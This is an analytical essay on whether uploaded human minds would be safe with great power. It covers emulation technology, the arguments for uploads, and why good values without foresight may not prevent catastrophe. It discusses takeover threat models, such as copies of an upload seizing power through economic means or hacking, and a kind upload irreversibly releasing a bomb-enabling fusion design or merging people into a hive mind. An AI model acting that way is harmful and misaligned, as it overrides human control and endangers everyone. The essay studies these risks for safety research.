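# Whether uploaded human minds would be safe with great power

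## Uploaded minds and the case that they would be safe

An upload is a particular person's mind running as software. Whole brain emulation would create one by scanning the person's brain and reproducing its workings on a computer closely enough that the program behaves as the person would. Nobody has done this for a human or even a fly.

Writers on AI safety care about uploads because they offer a second way to reach intelligence beyond the human level. AI companies are pursuing the first way, which is to train software on data. If that leads to a machine-learned superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, its aims will be whatever the training happened to produce. An upload would start with a particular person's memories, habits and, with luck, concern for others, so some writers think it would be safer to make powerful. The main objection is that a kind person with enough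 power can still cause a catastrophe they did not foresee.

### From a brain to a program

Uploading a mind has three steps: scanning the brain, reconstructing it and running the reconstruction. Current scanning methods destroy the brain. Researchers preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope, in enough detail to show single synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals. To reconstruct the brain, software traces each neuron's branches from slice to slice. People then check the result, because the software sometimes merges two neurons or splits one. This produces a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows which neurons touch and at how many points.

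To run an emulation, programmers model each neuron with an equation. In the simplest version, a simulated neuron collects incoming current, fires when it reaches a threshold, and resets. But the wiring diagram doesn't provide most of the numbers in that equation. It shows how many contacts there are between two cells, but not how strong each contact is, how long the signal takes, or how excitable the receiving cell is. To find the missing numbers, researchers need recordings from living brains, and these are scarce. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons individually and at the same time. For the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover roughly half.

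Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulating a brain from simulating it. A language model trained on a person's diary may copy the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer. A true emulation would either contain the memory or report that it was missing, because it reproduces the inner causes of the behaviour as well as the behaviour. The distinction matters for safety because the hope is that an upload would keep acting like the person in situations nobody had tested.

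### Where the technology stands

The best-known running brain models are of the fruit fly. In 2024 researchers finished a map of an adult female's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and a group at Berkeley turned it into a working model. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, little of the model came from measurement. The Berkeley group took the wiring from the map and gave every neuron the same electrical properties, since nobody can measure those properties cell by cell. Even so, when the group switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube, as it does in a real fly. In living flies, the group then activated the cells that the model had picked out, and found that some of its predictions held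 and some failed.

In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems announced that it had connected such a model to a virtual body, which walked, groomed and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* also reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, and hobbyists were soon posting videos of fly brains playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how several of these worked and wrote, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), "We have not uploaded flies." The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration had trained it on a single music track, and it failed on others.

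A mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping them would cost $200–300 million for imaging and a further $7–21 billion for human checking. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons thinks it could be done for about $100 million in five years, though elsewhere in the essay he says the low hundreds of millions. The estimates fell because of three inventions: a gel that swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve it, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and tracing software that needs far less human checking. No one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain with these methods.

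The human brain has 86 billion neurons. The largest piece imaged at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) extrapolates that a complete human map made with electron microscopes would cost $20–59 trillion. Schons guesses that a first working human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. Much of the difference in cost comes from proofreading, which Mineault and colleagues priced as human labour and which Schons expects software to take over. He calls his own figures optimistic and says the cost could be ten times higher and the date 20 to 50 years later.

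Another problem for the safety argument is that the first emulations may not have any particular person's conscience. Schons expects them to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to fill in the missing numbers. He considers transferring one person's whole identity even more speculative.

### What an upload could do that a person cannot

In a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon described what changes once a mind is software. It can run faster on faster hardware and be copied as quickly as any other file. Its operators can pause it, save it at a moment of peak productivity, and restart it from that copy whenever it tires or changes its mind. They can also edit it, but Salamon warned in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

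Speed and copying are enough to make an ordinary mind formidable, even if it becomes no cleverer. If 1,000 copies of one competent engineer each ran at 100 times human speed, every copy would live through 100 years in a calendar year, and the group would do 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 person-years of work. That is equivalent to 2,500 careers of forty years each.

Copying an upload adds workers, while running it faster gives it more time to think before others act. If a rival government deliberates for a week, an upload running at 100 times human speed has the equivalent of nearly two years to think. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an artificial mind might think up to a million times faster than a person, which comes to more than a thousand years of mental work in a day.

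Existing hardware is far from able to run a human mind at 100 times human speed. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, with wiring they had largely guessed from an MRI scan. The simulation ran 120 times slower than real time, so it would have to run 12,000 times faster to reach 100 times human speed. Faster thought also does not speed up chemical reactions or construction, so 100,000 person-years of thinking will not produce 100,000 person-years of experiments.

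Labour on that scale could still lead to great power, meaning the ability to make large changes to the world that others cannot stop or undo. Salamon imagined a clan of copies of one upload taking over by economic means or by hacking, then using its position to invent more powerful AI. The copies would start with the same memories and goals, so they would have fewer of the quarrels that slow down human organisations of that size.

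### The case for uploads

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed three possible reasons to want uploads to arrive before machine-learned superintelligence. People would understand uploads better, uploads would inherit human motives, and progress from human to superhuman ability would probably be slower.

The argument that people would understand uploaded minds is the most modest of these and perhaps the most solid, since everyone has a lifetime's practice at reading other people. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people could work naturally with a modelled human brain and apply the intuitions and moral frameworks they already use with each other. If it failed, it might at least fail in a human way, which people have some experience of catching.

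Salamon said of uploads, "They have our values." Human values are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so an engineer who builds a mind from scratch has to give it those values deliberately, while a mind scanned from a brain would start with them. At this point in the talk, Salamon showed a picture of marching soldiers to concede that inheriting human values has downsides.

The argument for slower improvement is that the brain is untidy. Evolution did not lay it out in neat modules that would be easy to improve, and Salamon compared it to "spaghetti code", programmers' term for code too tangled to change safely. This makes the mind hard to redesign, but its owners could still buy more computers, so I expect intelligence to rise slowly while output rises very fast.

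Salamon treated that speed as an advantage. If one project leads its rivals by four years and its uploads run at 1,000 times human speed, they have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. Uploads would also speed up along with the computers around them, so the AI programs they were testing would not seem to outpace them. Salamon did not think a world of uploads would last, since researchers who think faster can also build machine-learned AI sooner. The case for safety therefore depends on the uploads choosing to use the extra time to build it more carefully.

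Daniel Eth, who has compared the routes to advanced AI, goes further and argues that emulating especially moral people is the most likely path to safe artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide variety of mental tasks). Scanning better people is a natural reply to the marching soldiers. Mineault and colleagues are wary of this approach. They write that even a scan of Gandhi would raise hard questions about identity and values, and that identical twins lead very different lives despite their shared genes. They would rather copy selected features of the brain, such as its capacity for cooperation, than a whole person. Choosing whom to scan would also be hard.

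*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 proposal, gives the most exact version of the optimistic view. It argues that a lesser intelligence can, in principle, have a greater one on its side, because a person could scan her own brain and run the copy faster, and the copy would still love her family and want what she wants. Weak upload sufficiency holds that a typical upload cares at least a little about its original, so that it would protect her even if it had no rival left to check it. Strong upload sufficiency holds that near-perfect alignment between the two is possible, to the point where the upload acts purely on what the original wanted before the scan. The proposal expresses confidence in the weak claim but endorses the strong one only for some people. It also suggests that an upload would drift away from its original over time unless somebody took countermeasures.

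Weak upload necessity, the first of two companion claims, is that it is very difficult in practice to build a smarter agent aligned to a person without including an emulation of that person. Strong upload necessity is that a perfectly aligned successor has to be an emulation. The reasoning is that an AI which learns what you want by watching you must model you in more and more detail as its tasks multiply, until the model amounts to an upload. That may be right, but an AI might need to know a great deal about your wishes and nothing about how you bend your wrist when flossing, a possibility conceded in the proposal itself. The other argument is that many clever people have looked for a different solution and failed, which is weak evidence of impossibility in such a young field.

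*Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes a method for developers who cannot upload a person by scanning their brain. They would train a program on one person's behaviour and brain recordings until it imitated that person so well that it became, in effect, an upload. This method faces the problem of the diary, since a program can match someone's past actions without having the causes behind them. The paper's reasonable but untested answer is that brain recordings carry far more information than behaviour does, and that developers should train the imitator from scratch so that it does not begin much smarter than its subject.

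The definitions leave a larger gap, because upload sufficiency concerns only one upload and one original. The proposal's author rejects the idea of shared "human values" and advocates alignment to individuals only, so a dictator's upload could fully satisfy strong sufficiency and leave everyone else no better off, or worse off. For uploads to benefit the rest of humanity, the originals must have prosocial values, meaning that they care about other people's welfare for its own sake and want to treat them fairly. Many people have such values to a fair degree. For the sake of argument, we can assume that the technology works, the scan is faithful and the person is kind.

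### Aligned and safe

Such an upload would be aligned, in that it would be trying to do what the people concerned would want. But an aligned agent may not be safe, because safety means not causing a catastrophe, whatever the agent is trying to do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also defines safety by results in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, but more narrowly, as avoiding a loss of control over AI. People could keep every formal control over a well-meaning upload, enthusiastically approve its plan, and still suffer a catastrophe.

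Writing about uploads often moves from "aligned" to "safe" without comment. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is more careful than most. It grants that an upload would be aligned or mostly aligned "in a sense", but still counts the upload as a large risk because it would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. Both can be true. An upload might publish a design for a cheap fusion generator out of goodwill, without considering what else the design could be used for. Kindness would make the upload want to avoid harm, but it is far from obvious that kindness would also help it foresee where harm will come from.

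## Why good values are not enough without foresight

The argument against trusting a kind upload with great power has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The result of an action depends on the agent's aims, power and foresight, which is the ability to anticipate what an action will cause, including effects nobody asked about.
2. People's foresight is limited, and kindness does not remove the limit.
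3. People can live with mistakes while the mistakes are small and someone can undo them.
4. Great power makes mistakes large and irreversible.
5. Therefore, good aims guarantee safety only if foresight grows along with power.

Premise 3 explains why ordinary life gives little warning of the problem. Kind people make mistakes all the time and are still safe to live among, because somebody usually catches the mistakes. If a well-meaning mayor ruins the bus timetable, passengers complain the next morning and the old timetable is back within a month, so the mayor can get by with poor foresight.

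Premise 4 follows almost directly from what great power means, so a critic would do better to argue that an upload's foresight would keep up with its power, or that few of its mistakes would be ruinous. But its foresight starts out behind its power. A thousand fast copies of an engineer would at first know only what she knew and overlook whatever she would have overlooked. Their extra time to think should help them foresee some consequences, but not those that depend on facts nobody has discovered.

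Aims and foresight combine into four cases:

| | Adequate foresight | Inadequate foresight |
|---|---|---|
| **Good aims** | The agent sees the harm coming and avoids it. | The agent may cause a catastrophe that it would have hated to cause. |
| **Bad aims** | The agent does the harm it intends, with few surprises. | The agent's plans may fail, or may do far more damage than it intended. |

The usual case for uploads is that they would have good aims, which leaves open whether they would have foresight. Foresight protects against accidents whatever an agent's aims are. A selfish ruler who understands epidemics may be less likely to start one by mistake than a selfless one who does not. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) observes in *Which Future?* that the inventors of leaded petrol and of CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, meant to help humanity.

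How much foresight is enough also depends on how much power someone has. A shopkeeper may have enough foresight to run a shop but far too little to run a country. An upload could therefore move from the top left of the table to the top right just by gaining power, without becoming any less wise or kind.

### The fusion power generator

In 2020, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth published *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. He imagines asking GPT-N, a future successor to GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, to design a fusion generator simple enough to build in his garage and cheap enough to power his house. He builds the generator, and it works exactly as advertised. He shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power.

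He never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but it had no reason to mention the danger unasked. With the design in wide use, people will eventually work out how to do it, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead in a garage.

Nobody in this story needs bad aims until the end, when it is too late to take back the plans. Wentworth objects to the idea of making AI safer by limiting it to actions that humans can undo. He argues that sharing information is irreversible, and that an AI that cannot share information can do very little. The same applies to an upload, since thinking faster would mostly let it produce more designs, proofs and advice.

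Wentworth claims that "humans are not safe" because people do not fully understand what they want and lack the mental capacity to work out all the consequences of a change. For example, someone might retire to the seaside and find that they miss the office, either because they misjudged what they enjoy or because they never thought about what the town is like in winter. Such a mistake usually wastes some time and money. When a person can make large, irreversible changes, the harm may be large and permanent, and they often won't know which questions to ask beforehand. Wentworth extends the point to AI that imitates humans, and an upload would be the most complete imitation possible.

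Wentworth compares AI to a table saw, which is safe only if the operator uses it safely. That is usually fine for a saw, because its dangers are obvious. But powerful AI is valuable because it can handle problems too complicated for people to follow, and the dangers in those problems are likely to be hidden too. He likens people in this position to a two-year-old playing on top of the saw. Some saws now stop when the blade touches skin, and he would like AI designers to build in similar protection. An upload may lack it, because human minds evolved without having to spot dangers in things like blueprints for fusion generators.

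Readers of the scenario raised two good objections. One called it a story about misuse, in which dangerous technology reaches everybody, and wanted to restrict access to the model. But a small, well-meaning group with sole access could ask for the same generator, forget to ask the same question and release the same plans. If, as another reader supposed, 99 percent of the people who invented such a generator would see the danger and keep quiet, the world would still get the design from the other 1 percent.

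The other objection is that a design isn't enough to build a bomb. It also takes materials and a great deal of electricity, and governments watch for both. The history of nuclear weapons supports this. According to Nielsen, the American weapons designer Ted Taylor said he knew a way to make a bomb that was so simple he didn't want to describe it, and at least two people later drew up plausible designs. The shortage of fissile material, which the nuclear states guard fairly well, still prevents people from building such bombs.

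Wentworth stipulates that his generator gets round such obstacles. The strength of premise 4 depends on whether anything like that generator exists, which is an empirical question. Nielsen calls the worst possibilities "recipes for ruin", by which he means simple, inexpensive technologies that would end humanity. He thinks a superintelligence would very likely find some, though he acknowledges that people from other backgrounds find the idea implausible. He also worries about uploads because they would speed up the same race to discover things, but he cannot tell whether they would make the underlying problem better or worse.

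### Noticing problems as power grows

Wentworth later discussed the scenario with Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work on the same principles as the human brain. Wentworth wanted an AI that could use human values without copying the rest of human reasoning. He pointed out that the inventor of the generator goes wrong by failing to ask the right question about the world, not by being confused about values.

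Byrnes asked whether GPT-N mattered to the story, since it could equally be about a person who spends years designing the generator unaided and succeeds. Wentworth agreed that it basically could. That version fits uploads much better. An upload that invents the generator by itself has no adviser who already knows about the bomb, so asking more questions would help only if the upload could also find the answers.

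Byrnes thought ordinary measures could reduce the danger. Inventors could take compulsory courses in anticipating side effects, and red teams could search their designs for flaws. He granted that humans could never solve the problem completely this way, but argued that no possible AI could either, because no mind will ever be omniscient. He was also optimistic about building human-like minds that are unusually good at avoiding wishful thinking and intellectual laziness. Some people are already much better at this than others, and they still have fairly normal moral instincts.

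Wentworth argued that a system's ability to notice subtle problems should grow in proportion to its ability to design and build. A system that can design machines far beyond human understanding needs similarly superhuman reasoning about whether those machines will do what people intend.

Byrnes is right that nobody should demand omniscience. A red team would probably catch the bomb in Wentworth's story, because "could this be a weapon?" is an obvious question. But Byrnes hopes to remove failings of honesty and effort, and an honest, hard-working inventor can still miss a danger that nobody has thought to check for. He also cites variation among people, all of whom have roughly human power. This shows that some people are more careful than others, but not that the most careful would be careful enough with an upload's power.

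Byrnes also separates alignment from safety, though he leaves it to an AI's designers to judge what counts as a catastrophic accident. He describes two ways an AI could be aligned but unsafe. Its designers may not have thought carefully enough about what they wanted, as with the fusion generator. Or the AI may make a mistake, such as giving the wrong motivations to a more capable successor it builds.

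Salamon expected uploads to go on to build machine-learned AI, so a botched successor is a serious possibility. An upload could be kind, careful and entirely faithful to its original, and still lose control of the AI it built.

Even so, Byrnes thinks that alignment and safety nearly coincide in practice. If people had AI systems that sincerely wanted to help, they could first ask for help working out what those systems should do and how. He is modestly optimistic that humanity could muddle through from there. He says the plan would fail if developers could align AI for technical problems but not for reasoning about the future and human values.

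This is a good reason to prefer a kind upload to a hostile one, because a kind upload would at least take warnings seriously. It is a weaker reason to expect safety, because Byrnes is relying on advisers who foresee more than the people they advise. If an upload is no wiser than its original, it may well have overlooked the same things as everyone else.

### Accidents over millions of years

A debate on the Effective Altruism Forum treated the problem as one of time. It began under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which described a plan by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, to put more effort into winning an international halt to smarter-than-human AI. Two of the institute's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also believed that humanity should first make itself smarter, for instance by uploading, and leave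 AI alignment to those smarter people. A reader asked why the institute was not working to speed up uploading instead.

Another commenter objected that this plan assumed uploads would be safe. They wrote that "even the nicest human could accidentally obliterate the rest of us" if raised to superintelligence and left running for millions of subjective years. They imagined one upload whose physics experiment goes wrong, and another that merges everybody into a hive mind because it predicts this would be for the best. On this view, people today are fairly safe from one another only because none of them is vastly more powerful than the rest.

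The experimenter is wrong about physics, while the hive mind's creator might predict every physical result correctly and still be wrong about what the people inside it would want. Wentworth's point about wants applies here to other people's wants. An upload with good aims would care about getting both right, but could still make either mistake.

The reader who had asked about uploading replied that uploads would still be more likely to be safe than machine-learned superintelligence, because they would think and act much more like ordinary people. The objector agreed but thought the advantage might be worth only a few years. Both preferred a moratorium on advanced AI to uploading, and uploading to machine-learned superintelligence.

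A further reply was that a vastly more capable mind would also be much better at assessing risks and reflecting on morality, so it should find it easier to make the chance of a catastrophic mistake tiny. On this view, anyone who doubted that should also think AI alignment hopeless, in which case a temporary pause would only delay catastrophe. The objector answered that such minds would still be human, and that even the most intelligent and rational humans make mistakes. They accepted the point about pauses, and said that a pause should be indefinite, or last at least until the world had agreed to go ahead and had democratically accepted the remaining risk.

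Neither commenter put a number on "tiny". A small chance of disaster is much more dangerous for somebody who faces it every day for a thousand years than for somebody who faces it a few times.

### How small risks add up

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had a similar complaint about *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. He took Wentworth to be arguing that nobody can guarantee a tool will never cause harm, which is true even of a knife, and he thought this too obvious to be worth saying. An argument for worrying about a risk should show that the risk is reasonably large, given both its probability and the harm it would do.

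That is a fair demand to make of the five-step argument, because its conclusion also contains the word "guarantee". Suppose that an upload makes a series of important decisions and that each one has the same small chance, p, of causing a catastrophe. The chance that a single decision turns out all right is 1 − p. If the decisions are independent, the chance that n of them all turn out all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

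total risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is one in a million, and the upload makes one such decision per subjective day while running at 1,000 times human speed. In one calendar year it makes 365,000 such decisions, and the total risk is about 31 percent. If the same person made one such decision a day at ordinary speed for sixty years, the total risk would be about 2 percent. The upload is as careful as the person, but its risk is higher because it makes far more decisions.

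To keep the risk in one calendar year below 1 percent, the upload would need a p of about one in 36 million. To keep the risk over a million subjective years below 1 percent, it would need a p of about one in 36 billion.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often a kind and powerful person faces a decision that could be catastrophic, and once a day may be a large overestimate. If the upload faced such a decision once a subjective year, the risk in the first calendar year would be only about 0.1 percent.

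Independence is an assumption too, and it can overstate the danger. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the upload would never make this kind of mistake, and a 50 percent chance that its p is two in a million. The average p is still one in a million, but the first year's risk falls to 26 percent, and the total risk never exceeds 50 percent, however long the upload runs.

The most doubtful assumption is that p stays the same. If it starts at one in a million and falls by 1 percent after every 1,000 decisions, the expected number of catastrophic decisions over an unlimited future is:

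1,000 × 0.000001 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1

The total risk therefore stays below 10 percent, even if the upload runs forever. The results are sensitive to how fast the improvement comes and whether it ever stops:

| Chance of catastrophe per decision | Risk after 1 calendar year | After 10 years | After 1,000 years (a million subjective years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one in a million | 31% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
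| Always one in 100 million | 0.4% | 3.6% | 97% |
| Starts at one in a million, falls 1% every 1,000 decisions | 9.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Starts at one in a million, falls 0.1% every 1,000 decisions | 26% | 62% | 63% |
| Starts at one in a million, falls 1% every 1,000 decisions, stops at one in 100 million | 9.3% | 12% | 98% |

Both sides of the forum debate could be right, each about a different row. A mind that keeps improving can run for a million years with bounded risk. But if it stops improving while any risk remains, a long enough run will almost certainly end in disaster. Byrnes's remark that no mind is omniscient makes it plausible that the risk can't fall below some limit, but it doesn't show where that limit would be.

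Even in the optimistic third row, nearly all the danger comes early. At this speed the upload makes 1,000 decisions per calendar day, and it faces half of its lifetime risk in the first 69 days, when it has the least experience with its new power.

### Learning from mistakes

Shah had something like a falling p in mind. Wentworth had answered Shah's first complaint with a story about an aircraft whose wing-flap and landing-gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept pulling the wrong one and retracting the wheels. A small rubber wheel attached to the landing-gear lever fixed the problem for every later pilot. Wentworth argued that a designer who deals with a danger takes the risk once, whereas leaving it to users repeats the risk every time somebody uses the system, and some of those uses will end badly.

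Shah found this much clearer but still too strong. He suspected that accident rates had been falling for at least a few centuries, as people learned how accidents happen and took more care with dangerous technology. People also build tools to catch errors, as programmers do with debuggers, and hand some of the work to others. He saw no reason the rate could not keep falling towards zero. If people roll Wentworth's dice at an exponentially falling rate, the total number of rolls never passes a fixed limit. The calculation that kept the risk below 10 percent has the same form.

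Air travel is an example in Shah's favour. Nielsen reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years, or roughly 7.5 percent a year. If an upload started with a one-in-a-million risk per decision and reduced it by 7.5 percent every *subjective* year, its total risk over an unlimited future would be about half a percent. If it improved by that much every *calendar* year instead, it would make 365,000 decisions between improvements, and its total risk would be about 99 percent.

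Whether an upload's speed helps it gain foresight depends on where the lessons come from. An upload can reread its own reasoning at full speed, but it would still have to wait twenty years to see whether a new chemical causes cancer in people twenty years after exposure. The more it has to learn from how the world responds, the less its speed helps it learn, even though it keeps making decisions just as fast.

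The airlines also learned from crashes. When three Comets, the first commercial jets, broke up in the air in the early 1950s, the manufacturer strengthened the cabin and its windows. The crashes killed everyone on board but left the engineers and all other passengers alive to benefit from the changes. Nielsen adds that this sort of correction works well when the product harms customers quickly and visibly, but badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on third parties, as with air pollution. Wentworth's generator would have both problems, since customers would enjoy cheap power for years before anybody built a bomb, and the bomb could kill people who had never owned a generator.

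Some errors leave nobody to learn from them. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would be inert. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation, but weapons designers learned how lithium-7 behaves. Eight years earlier, physicists had investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and had concluded that it would not. If they had been wrong, nobody would have been left to correct the theory.

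The nitrogen calculation is also the best evidence that learning can still work in such cases. The physicists thought of the danger before any accident had revealed it, and they checked it with knowledge gained elsewhere. A careful upload could do the same, and could study smaller failures and near misses that have the same causes as the large one. But it couldn't rely on trial and error to reveal a danger it hadn't thought of. For such errors, p falls only if the upload learns from something other than the error itself.

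A clean first year would also be a poor reason to give the upload more power, because one is likely even if p is one in a million. At that value, the upload has a 69 percent chance of getting through its first calendar year without a catastrophe. If p is a hundred times smaller, the chance is 99.6 percent.

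## Why people fail to foresee what their actions cause

Whether an upload would make fewer mistakes depends on why people miss the effects of their actions. An upload's extra time to think would help with some of the causes but do little about others.

### Merton's five sources

The sociologist Robert Merton published the classic paper on the subject, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, in 1936. He gave five reasons why deliberate action has effects that nobody expected, and pointed out that these effects need not be bad.

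The simplest reason is ignorance. Some facts are unknown to everybody, but people also act without gathering the available facts, because they have limited time and energy and can't put off their decisions. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed could do 1,000 hours of reading in an hour, so it could learn many of the available facts before acting. Reading would not give it facts that only an experiment would reveal.

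People also make mistakes with the facts they have. They misjudge the present situation, draw the wrong conclusion about the future, choose the wrong action or carry out the right one badly. Merton thought a common mistake was to assume that whatever worked before will work again. A manager who has rescued three small firms by cutting staff may try the same thing on a hospital. More thought is a good remedy for this if the manager thinks to question the habit, but a poor one for wishful thinking, because a wishful thinker may only use the extra time to find better excuses.

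Merton called his third source the "imperious immediacy of interest". Someone wants the intended result so much that they ignore the action's other effects. Selfish people do this, but rescuers are also prone to it. A kind upload that watches children die of a disease it can cure will not want to spend another month looking for side effects, even though it would have the time.

Basic values can have a similar effect when people feel they must act a certain way whatever follows. Merton's example came from the sociologist Max Weber. Some Protestants worked hard and lived frugally as a religious duty, which made them rich, and their wealth then made them less frugal. An upload convinced that knowledge belongs to everybody might publish a dangerous design on principle. Because it wasn't deciding by consequences, thinking more about them would not stop it unless it also rethought the principle.

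Finally, a prediction can change what it predicts, because people who hear a forecast about themselves can act on it. Karl Marx forecast that wealth would become concentrated and workers would grow poorer. Merton suggested that this forecast encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose a traffic app forecasts a delay of F minutes on a bridge, and longer forecasts scare drivers away, so that the real delay is 30 − F minutes. If the app forecasts 20 minutes, drivers wait 10. Only a forecast of 15 minutes comes true, because that is where F = 30 − F. To find it, the forecaster has to know how drivers respond, and their response may change once they learn how the app works. An upload with great power would find this harder, because far more people would be watching what it said and did.

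### Small errors that grow

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz repeated part of a computer simulation of the weather. He restarted it halfway through and typed in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while and then produced completely different weather. The model magnified small differences, so the rounding changed the result even though Lorenz had made no mistake about the model's laws.

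If an error starts at size e and doubles at every step, its size after n steps is:

error = e × 2ⁿ

Suppose a forecaster measures the temperature to within 0.001°C and the error doubles every day. After ten days the error is about 1°C, and after fourteen it is about 16°C, so the forecast is useless. A thermometer a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten days, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. For another ten days, the forecaster would need a thermometer a million times more precise than the original.

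Thinking harder does very little to extend a weather forecast. A perfect reasoner with the same measurements would run into the same limit, and each improvement in measurement extends the forecast less than one would expect. Economies, ecosystems and politics are even harder to predict, because nobody has equations for them as good as a meteorologist's.

Details are harder to predict than general tendencies. Nobody can forecast London's weather for each day of next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Similarly, an upload could see that releasing a contagious virus is a bad idea without knowing who will infect whom. People also manage unpredictable systems by making corrections as they go. A pilot doesn't have to predict each gust of wind, because he or she can correct the plane's course afterward. An upload couldn't correct an irreversible action, so it would have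 to predict the effects correctly beforehand.

### People and species that adapt

An action can make even an accurate picture of the world out of date. Suppose a patient carries ten billion bacteria, and one in a billion can survive an antibiotic. The drug kills all but ten. If the survivors double every half hour and nothing else stops them, the patient will have ten billion again in about fifteen hours, all of them resistant.

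People also change their behavior in response to an intervention. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, and that this had cancelled out the lives saved. Later research mostly found a much smaller effect, so adaptation doesn't necessarily make an intervention fail. But a planner who ignores it will often misjudge the size of the benefit. If an upload became known for rescuing people from disasters, for example, some people would stop buying insurance.

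Thinking helps people predict the direction of an adaptation more than its form. Alexander Fleming, the discoverer of penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that low doses could make microbes resistant, but he could not have predicted which genes would be responsible or in which hospital resistance would appear. An upload's speed would be a large advantage against human opponents, since it could consider many of their countermoves while they were still deciding what to do. Speed would help less against bacteria, which adapt by producing billions of variants at once rather than by planning.

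### Mistakes about what people will want

Psychologists call predictions of how someone will feel about an event affective forecasting.

In *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest Upon Biased Beliefs?*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2022) tested how accurately home buyers predict their own life satisfaction. They used a German survey that interviews the same people every year and asks how satisfied they are with their lives and how satisfied they expect to be in five years. The sample had over 800 future owners, and the scale ran from 0 to 10, according to the University of Basel, where both economists work. For people moving from a rented home into one they had bought, the economists compared forecasts made just before and just after the move with the satisfaction the same people reported five years later. They adjusted for age and for differences between individuals, so that habitual optimists would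 not distort the result.

The home buyers became more satisfied, but on average they had expected a larger and longer-lasting gain. People who moved to another rented home made the same mistake to a much smaller degree, so moving house explains only part of it. Among the buyers, only those who cared a lot about income, success and being able to buy things made a significant error.

In an earlier working paper, *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (2017), Odermatt and Stutzer made the same comparison for people who had just married, lost a spouse, lost a job or become disabled. In general, people overestimated how long such events would affect them. The University of Basel's *Happiness research* (2019) adds that people adapt easily to material goods but less easily to social circumstances, so they are especially likely to make mistakes when they trade one for the other.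 Consistent with this, an older study by Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues found that when American students predicted how happy they would be in different dormitories, they gave too much weight to the buildings and too little to the people they would live with.

These are errors of degree, since the home buyers were right that owning a home would make them happier. This evidence doesn't show that people usually want things that make them miserable. But the buyers were forecasting their own feelings about a familiar kind of purchase, while an upload with great power would be forecasting other people's feelings about things nobody has tried, such as the forum commenter's hive mind. More thought might help people weigh what they already know more accurately, but a home buyer would do better to ask people who own homes. Nobody can ask the members of a hive mind before one exists, and if they turned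 out to be happy, it would be hard to tell whether they had got what they wanted or their wants had changed.

### Cluelessness about the long run

All these causes concern effects that somebody might, with luck, have foreseen. Philosophers have also asked whether anybody can foresee even a small part of what an action causes over centuries. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the best-known statement of the problem, imagines a bandit, Richard, raiding a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. Richard kills everybody except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

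Richard could not have known, and ordinary people are in the same position. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* describes the argument that changing who exists in one generation changes at least twice as many people in the next, then four times as many, then eight. If that doubling continued without overlap, it would pass a billion people in 30 generations. Much smaller acts can start the process. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds. That delay can change which sperm fertilises an egg, so that a different child is born.

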